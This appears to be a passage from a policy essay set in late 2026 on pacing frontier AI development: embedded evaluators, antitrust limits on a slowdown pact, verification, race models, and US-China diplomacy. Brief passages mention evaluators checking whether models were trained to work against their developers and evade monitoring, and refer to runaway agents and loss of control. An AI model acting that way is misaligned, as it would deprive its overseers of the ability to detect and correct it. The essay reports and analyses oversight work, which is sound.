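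Some signatories added personal comments that show how hard they think this will be. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. His colleague Micah Carroll worried that competition between countries would leave less and less room for error. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms even before the government got involved. The signatures don't bind the signatories' employers. Meta's chief scientist signed, but Mark Zuckerberg later suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down.

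Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps on 12 September:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team continuing access like an employee's, so that the team can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
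- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make their models safe, without stopping training. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. A developer whose model passed a capability threshold might also have to meet safety conditions before going further.

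The other chief executives were quick to respond, but they promised much less than Amodei had proposed.

| Who | Response | New commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier | To admit evaluators with employee-level access |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supported the general direction | None |
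| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed | None |

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. None of the supporters named a rate of progress they would accept, so rivals had nothing to match and nobody could accuse the supporters of cheating.

They were a little more specific on 30 November. According to Axios, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Amodei now wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

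Anthropic itself waits only 14 days. The difference roughly indicates how much further the company is willing to go if its rivals have to do the same, and also suggests that Amodei doesn't expect a voluntary agreement to be enough.

### What the developers have carried out

By early December, no developers had publicly agreed on a limit to their pace. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to monitor their systems and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Axios noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Most of the concrete progress has been with evaluators.

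CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial that OpenAI began before Amodei's essay. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what OpenAI agreed to in November.

| | OpenAI trial, 21 July to 11 August | Anthropic, from 15 October | OpenAI, agreements of 16 November |
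|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | Six METR employees | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but usually not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Whatever each assessment needs, such as unfinished models, code and training data |
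| **Publication** | A broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted | Anthropic can't veto findings and can redact only narrow categories. METR can object publicly | For Apollo, two reports. OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |

The right to publish has clearly improved since the summer. But Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and he sees them as a possible retreat. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In a later post, Mowshowitz says neither company is giving evaluators everything "employee-like access" implies.

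CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and evaluators depend on employees to point out what is missing from the documents.

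The teams are small too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. By comparison, large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six than none, and calls the arrangement a pilot.

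OpenAI's evaluators are starting with alignment and safeguards. For example, Apollo will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch them. This work is useful, but it wouldn't reveal whether OpenAI had broken an agreement to slow down. METR has come closer to measuring speed by estimating how much research at Anthropic has accelerated.

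### Why a pact could break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, which means they don't ask about motives or actual effects. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

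Holland & Knight warns that a pacing pact could count as a restriction of output, since competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. If a court saw the pact as only that, a safety justification probably wouldn't make it lawful.

In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous work, but the court held that a defence can't rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competition makes them cut corners would be making an uncomfortably similar argument.

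The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and production. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. But the act doesn't generally cover promises to restrict a partner's other research, or agreements about how partners market their own products. Two developers could probably run a joint alignment laboratory under the act, but it would give little protection to a promise to stop their separate work on capabilities.

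| What rivals might do | Likely position under antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each admits evaluators by its own decision | Safe, because there is no agreement between competitors |
| Share technical details of attacks and vulnerabilities | Usually safe |
| Do alignment research together | Rule of reason, with limited damages if they notify the government |
| Agree on safety tests that every model must pass | Probably rule of reason, but riskier if the tests shut out smaller rivals |
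| Agree on a limit to training or a common release date | Possibly illegal per se |

Developers that slow down independently don't break Section 1 just because they all do it. But it is hard to prove that they acted independently after their chief executives discussed the idea in public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

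The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

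The case gives companies' lawyers a reason to discourage the precise public promises that would make an agreement to slow down easier to trust. But a lawsuit alone doesn't show that the companies did anything illegal, and agreeing that the industry should slow down is very different from agreeing to do it.

### Do the developers need an exemption?

Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

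Current and former officials of both parties are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, says existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

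The critics are right about most safety cooperation, but they haven't shown that a pact to slow down would be legal. In 2014, the government said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers this a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but notes that it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates, which the waiver is supposed to allow.

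Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A favourable answer would make a narrow agreement much less risky. But private lawsuits like the one filed in September would still be possible unless a law barred them.

Congress could also require every developer to slow down, and then the developers wouldn't need an agreement with each other. They are generally free to lobby for such a law together. Amodei argues that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI development because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate. But he says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that laws can take time, so companies should work on voluntary standards at the same time.

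### What an inspector would have to see

Three kinds of evidence would matter most to a rival, and each leaves room for cheating.

| What the pact limits | What an inspector needs | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Records of all the chips it owns or rents, and what they are doing | Train at an undeclared site, or find methods that get more from the same chips |
| Training runs | A list of runs, with their size, purpose and dates | Split one large run into several small ones |
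| Internal deployment | Which models its staff and agents use, and for what | Describe capabilities research as safety research |

Internal deployment is probably the hardest to check. The New Indian Express compares the problem with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

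An inspector inside the company can see more of its work, but still has to classify it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a limit on total risk, enforced by outside assessors, who would have to identify when AI systems were automating AI research. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company that reached this limit every month would create a risk of about 11% over a year. Nobody can yet measure such risks precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

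In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. This is a reason to base a first agreement on things inspectors can verify, such as training dates and chip counts, even though they are only loosely related to danger. It is much easier to establish whether a training run stopped on 1 March than whether a model is aligned.

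How often inspectors report also matters. If they report only at the end of a four-month project, a cheater can collect four months of gains, and the weight needed for restraint rises to 0.84 a month. Monthly reports would lower it to 0.5. Each report could state only whether the company had kept to each limit, had broken it, or hadn't provided enough evidence.

### Who could check?

METR is the obvious candidate to inspect a pact because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could apply the same standard to both and tell each whether the other was complying. But CNA says that companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals. Anthropic usually withholds details of its model architecture for this reason, and METR's staff on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. Inspectors for a pact would need permission to share their verdict outside the embedded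 team without sharing the evidence behind it.

Cloud companies could provide a second check, since they know how much computing power they rent to a developer and could confirm its figures. This works less well when the cloud company is a competitor, as Google is, or a large investor, as Microsoft is in OpenAI.

The inspectors also need funding that the inspected company doesn't control. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

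Nonprofit evaluators have connections too. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, notes that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that METR is biased, and METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. But OpenAI or Google might reasonably want a say in who inspects a competitor. The parties could pay into a common fund and let each choose one of the inspectors sent to the others.

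*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on how developers could pause together, includes a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models and they all pause if any model fails. This keeps a developer from pulling ahead when a rival's model fails. But if each of five models had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of everyone pausing would be 41%. The developers would be tempted to choose an easy test or hide a bad result from the auditor.

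### Developers outside the agreement

Suppose the members of a pact are four months ahead of the best developer outside it. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up in four months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up in eight months, and at three-quarters speed, in 16. In every case, by the time the outsider catches up, the frontier is four months behind where it would have been had the members kept going at full speed. Slowing down more uses up their lead sooner, and they can't delay the frontier by more than the length of that lead without letting an outsider pass them.

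This is a serious problem for a purely American pact. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei would try to lengthen America's lead by restricting China's access to chips and to American models.

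The estimate of four months is somewhat pessimistic if outsiders learn from the leaders' releases, because a slowdown by the leaders would then slow the outsiders too. But if a member quits before an outsider catches up, the estimate is too optimistic. For example, a developer in third place might leave as soon as it expected to fall to fourth.

The members can't easily force an outsider to join. If they jointly pressed cloud companies not to rent it chips, they could face another antitrust claim, for an illegal boycott. They could share safety research only with each other, but this would make outsiders more dangerous as well as less competitive. A pact could instead let anyone join on the same terms and commit its members only until a named outsider was, say, only two months behind them. This would reassure members that slowing down wouldn't let the outsider overtake them, but it would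 also give them a reason to exaggerate how close the outsider was.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Many critics suspect that the companies want to slow their competitors. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would strangle new companies and create an AI cartel. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He says a large developer with one family of models can afford audits and assessments, but the many businesses that make small custom models can't. A rule requiring a certificate at each new level of capability could also help developers that already have one.

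The critics sometimes get facts wrong. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it, but according to Tom's Guide, $1 billion is the minimum each company expects to invest in AI safety over five years. Still, their general suspicion is reasonable, since companies do ask for rules that hurt their competitors, and two of the loudest supporters of pacing lead the field.

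One reply is that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. This is true, but it is also the reply that would justify the heaviest burden on small developers. The New Indian Express argues instead that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company doesn't usually capture a government that is punishing it. This isn't very convincing either, because a company can be on bad terms with one part of a government and still benefit from its rules.

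A better reply is that a limit's effect depends on which developers it slows down. A limit on only the most capable models would slow the leaders while everyone behind them caught up, which is the opposite of what a cartel of leaders would want, unless they expected to lose their lead anyway. A fixed cost for every developer, including small ones, would protect the leaders in the way Sacks describes.

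The criticism applies to some versions of pacing much more than others. Developers that want to answer it could support limits that start at a high level of capability and expire unless renewed. They could keep prices, customers and product plans out of their talks and publish the minutes. They could also accept a limit that burdens the largest companies the most. Musk's and Hassabis's replies in September contained nothing like these measures.

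## Acting among governments that are also competing

Unlike a pact between companies, a government can make every developer under its authority take the same precaution, so that none of them loses customers to the others by being careful. But the government may itself fear falling behind another country, and its rules may not apply to foreign developers.

Developer A in the first example loses market share worth 30 if it tests while others release at once, and bears expected damage of 20 if it skips the tests. Suppose two-thirds of the lost customers would go to B, in the same country, and one-third to C, abroad. A law that makes B test too cuts A's loss from testing to 10. Skipping the tests would still bring expected damage of 20, so A has no reason to evade the law, even though C ignores it. If more than two-thirds of the customers went to C, A would still want to skip the tests.

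A country's law also applies to C if it covers every model sold in that country, wherever the seller is based. It has much less effect on models that C uses only at home, for research or for its own army.

### Laws that bind rivals alike

| Law | In force | What it asks of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable models, secure them and report serious incidents |
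| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Disclose safety procedures and incidents |

The European law is the most demanding of the four, since it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. It also covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. But it doesn't define how much risk is too much, so two developers can both comply and still differ a lot in how careful they are.

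At the federal level, the United States had only a pledge without legal force, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks the accord loses some reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill, so the accord changes a developer's best response only if the developer values those more than being ahead of its competitors.

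Amodei's November essay asked Congress for much more than the outside tests and blocking power he already wanted. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers would also have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic received the essay coolly. Others think he asks for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI.

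The midterm elections improved the chances of a federal AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress.

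### When regulation helps and when it does harm

A rule can be bad even if it binds everyone equally. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) uses a model to examine when a race needs a rule. The experiment with strangers described earlier is based on that model.

As in the experiment, developers race in pairs for a large prize, collect small benefits along the way and risk a setback that wipes out their earnings if they skip precautions. Precautions cost money as well as speed. The model has three strategies:

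- **Always Safe** takes precautions in every round.
- **Always Unsafe** never does.
- **Conditionally Safe** starts with precautions and then copies its rival's last move.

The developers don't calculate a best response. They tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, so successful strategies spread.

In a *short race*, the prize is worth far more than the small benefits along the way. If the prize is 100 and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, two safe developers earn 50 each on average. In the same time, an unsafe developer could win one and a half races against safe rivals, earning 150, or split one and a half prizes with an unsafe rival, earning 75. The unsafe developer's expected earnings are these amounts multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback.

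Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if 75 times the chance of avoiding a setback is above 50, which means the risk of a setback is below 33%. If half of a developer's rivals are safe and half unsafe, Always Safe averages 25 and Always Unsafe averages 112.5 times the chance of avoiding a setback, so safety spreads only if the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would earn more if everyone were safe, yet unsafe development takes over. Conditionally Safe can't prevent this, because it falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

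In general, if unsafe development is *s* times as fast, the conflict lies between risks of 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

In a *long race*, the prize is distant, so the small benefits earned each round matter more. With the payoffs from the experiment, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. A Conditionally Safe developer facing an unsafe one soon stops taking precautions, so it also earns nearly 2. It finishes just behind and so avoids setbacks, which only affect winners and tied developers. Copying the other developer is now a good defence, and safety spreads once the risk of a setback is above 25%.

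| Race | Risk of a setback | What spreads | What earns developers more overall | Effect of compulsory safety on their earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers them |
| Short | 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Raises them |
| Short | Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little |
| Long | Below 25% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers them |
| Long | 25% to 50% | Safe | Unsafe | Keeps them low |
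| Long | Above 50% | Safe | Safe | Little |

Regulation raises developers' earnings only in the second row. In the first and fourth rows, it slows useful work to prevent setbacks that developers could withstand. In the fifth, developers are already more cautious than is good for them, and a safety rule would make that permanent.

This is a real argument against regulating every kind of AI in the same way, but it has little bearing on catastrophes, because a setback in the model hurts only the developer that skipped precautions, and "social interest" means the developers' combined earnings. Suppose the race is short and the risk is 20%. After losing 30 to setbacks, two unsafe developers together earn 120 in the time that two safe ones earn 100. If outsiders lose more than 20, or two-thirds of what the developers lose, the unsafe race is worse for society. Outsiders would probably lose far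 more than that if a system attacked hospitals or helped someone make a weapon.

*The IAEA Solution* further criticizes the evolutionary approach for leaving out strategic choice and assuming that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. That assumption is doubtful if one failure can harm everyone. A regulator also has to guess whether the race is short or long, and developers themselves disagree about that.

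### Trading technology for restraint

Even when no law binds a foreign rival, its government may accept a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, a July 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines one in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy in return for a promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have, partly because of the treaty and partly because of alliances.

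If the leader pays the laggard a single large sum to stay out of the race, the laggard can take the money and go back to racing. Regular payments fail because the leader has no need to keep paying once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

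If the stakes of winning are high and ordinary AI advances are also valuable, the laggard therefore has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some conditions, the gap between them must be neither too small nor too large. According to the draft, such bargains can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. For example, a leader that hides its discoveries usually can't sell products based on them without the laggard noticing.

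It is hard to find something to share that doesn't speed up the dangerous research. Critics of the nuclear bargain say that civilian assistance spread weapons technology, and civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI, where the same chips and training methods produce a medical model and a hacking model. American and Chinese developers could fairly safely share methods for testing models or keeping them under control, but these may not be valuable enough to secure much restraint in return.

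### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats instead of gifts in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

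Katzke and Futerman argue that the same threat of attack is a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using it to maintain a stable order, with clear rules for escalation and data centres far from cities.

The main objection is that sabotage may not be reliable enough to deter anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values a successful bid at 100, mutual restraint at 40 and a bid that its rivals wreck at 20. It holds back only if sabotage works more than 75% of the time. If success is worth 200 instead, sabotage has to work about 89% of the time.

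A bid for superintelligence has no moment as obvious as a missile launch, which was the trigger in nuclear deterrence. Steady progress by several companies might never look like a bid. A state that attacks early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits, the other side may already have copied the model to a hidden site.

Under the proposal, a developer's buildings and staff could become military targets because of what a foreign government believes the developer is planning. The developer would therefore have good reason to let outsiders confirm that it isn't doing what that government fears.

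### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the developers' calls for a slower pace in September. According to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei's essay had said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so Beijing had reasons to object to the essay besides wanting to develop AI quickly.

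Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent says the talks are meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

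Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never act alone in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached an understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but vague, because nobody has said which actions are major or how either side would check the other's compliance.

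*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi also called for joint work against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

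The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough from Xi and Trump's meeting in Shenzhen. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures. The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Public statements are a poor guide to what either government would sign. Xi can call for human control without being held to it while Trump refuses global rules, and Trump can praise a dialogue that places no limits on anyone. The incident channel is a small but real gain because each side can use it to explain an attack by runaway agents before the other decides the attack was deliberate.

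### Amodei's list of possible agreements

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements between rival states from easiest to hardest. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes these agreements.

| Agreement | Main obstacles | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons | People can remove the safeguards from downloaded models, and states can hide weapons programmes | No treaty. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is a similar kind of narrow limit |
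| Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Testers may learn secrets, and a model used only inside a company or ministry never reaches release | The dialogue is supposed to share testing practices |
| Set a speed limit on AI that improves itself | Nobody can see from outside which model is doing the research | Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for American law |
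| Limit the overall pace, or pause | A hidden project could win outright, and inspectors would have to cover all large-scale computing | Trump refuses, and Amodei himself calls a pause infeasible and undesirable |

The first agreement is the easiest because a state gives up almost nothing by joining it. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so their interests nearly align on this use. But they can't easily enforce the ban when people already have the models. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement that didn't cover them would leave out much of the problem.

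Amodei argues that both sides would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit, since they would still move somewhat fast. He compares it to treaties that capped the number of missiles. Missile caps were much easier to check from outside, though.

The length of the wait also matters, because even a wait that seems short can cover most of the year. If a developer trained four frontier models a year, a 90-day wait for each would cover 360 days. Each model could start helping with research only at about the time its successor arrived, so the research would always run one model behind. A 60-day wait would still cover two-thirds of the year. This would seriously slow a developer that depends on its newest model, but would only slightly slow one whose older models are nearly as useful.

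Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" currently. Her judgement fits the last two agreements much better than the first two.

### Lobbying for binding rules

As in the example at the start, the best reason for a developer to lobby is that a law lets it be careful without losing ground to its domestic rivals. OpenAI called for mandatory rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's first essay (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). A developer that already pays for tests and monitoring gains if its competitors have to pay too.

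There are legitimate reasons to hold back from legislating. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei admits that fixed safety requirements can misdirect effort. Even under Anthropic's own voluntary rules, a company could easily spend 95% of its effort on requirements that mattered very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a mistake in its own policy within a week, but Congress may take years to correct a law.

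Rules also create power that someone can abuse. In Freedom Bunker's account, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does want to limit the government's blocking power to four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and to guard against political favouritism. He doesn't explain how those safeguards would survive a hostile president.

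The charge of self-interest comes from several critics. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get rules that would mainly hurt open models. According to The Times of Israel, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, responded to Amodei's September essay by writing that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would be setting limits for everyone else.

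The details of the rules a developer asks for are some evidence of its motives, though its motives don't show whether the rules are good. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only its own advantage would ask for the opposite on both points, as the industry has often done. But Anthropic already does a version of most of what it wants to make compulsory, so the rules would burden it less than they would burden a newcomer.

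A developer can make its lobbying easier to trust by supporting at least one rule that would hurt it more than its rivals. It can also publish its private submissions to lawmakers, so that outsiders can compare them with its essays.

### Accepting or refusing military work

A developer that sells to its country's armed forces helps one of the competing governments. People usually defend this by arguing that democracies need to protect themselves, and that a careful developer will build safer military systems than a careless one would. Amodei goes further and wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, cyberdefences and AI-powered drones.

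The objection is that if American models make American forces more effective, China has more reason to hurry its own military AI, and both armies may then trust systems that nobody has tested properly. Military customers can also keep a developer from publishing what it learns about failures.

Refusing alone may not achieve much. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Its refusal did show other engineers that they had some power over their employers, which is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind.

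Anthropic accepted work from the Pentagon but set limits on it. In March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company in a dispute over its refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while OpenAI made its own agreement.

One supplier's limit is weak if the customer can go elsewhere, so here too a law would change the best response. Amodei wants a law that bans domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and puts their use abroad under the oversight of courts, legislators and senior commanders. His main fear, according to The Decoder, is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. If every supplier had to build in the same controls, a developer could refuse to remove them without losing the contract to a rival.

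### Supporting or opposing export controls

Amodei supports stricter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. He wrote in his September essay that American companies shouldn't slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to continue. According to The Indian Express' summary, he hopes widening the American lead over the next three to five years will leave more room to negotiate limits later.

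Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. The bills would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, and help officials trace where chips end up.

A longer lead can leave more time for safety. In the public version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most time the leader can spend on precautions is its lead divided by its rival's enmity. With a lead of nine months and an enmity of 0.5, that limit is 18 months. But controls that lengthen the lead may also make the rival more hostile. If they lengthened the lead to 12 months and raised enmity to 0.8, the limit would fall to 15 months. On this model, controls make the race safer only if they lengthen the lead by a larger percentage than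 they raise enmity.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Amodei ignores the *security dilemma*, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and push both into an arms race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too, and how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

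Amodei expects a wider gap to get China to negotiate, but in Stafford and Trager's draft on knowledge sharing, too wide a gap can remove the leader's own reason to bargain.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Amodei also wants measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on a better model's answers. Those measures would protect Anthropic's sales. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Senator Jim Banks says the company spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his. A developer that supports controls for safety reasons could say in advance what it would do with the extra time, because the safety argument would fail if a longer lead only produced faster releases.

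### Is "China will not stop" evidence or assumption?

All of these choices depend on what China would do, which people often assume they know. The claim "China will not stop" can mean two things.

One meaning is that China won't stop while the United States keeps racing, and there is good evidence for this. The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and their models keep improving. Beijing hasn't offered to slow down unilaterally, and there is little reason to expect it to.

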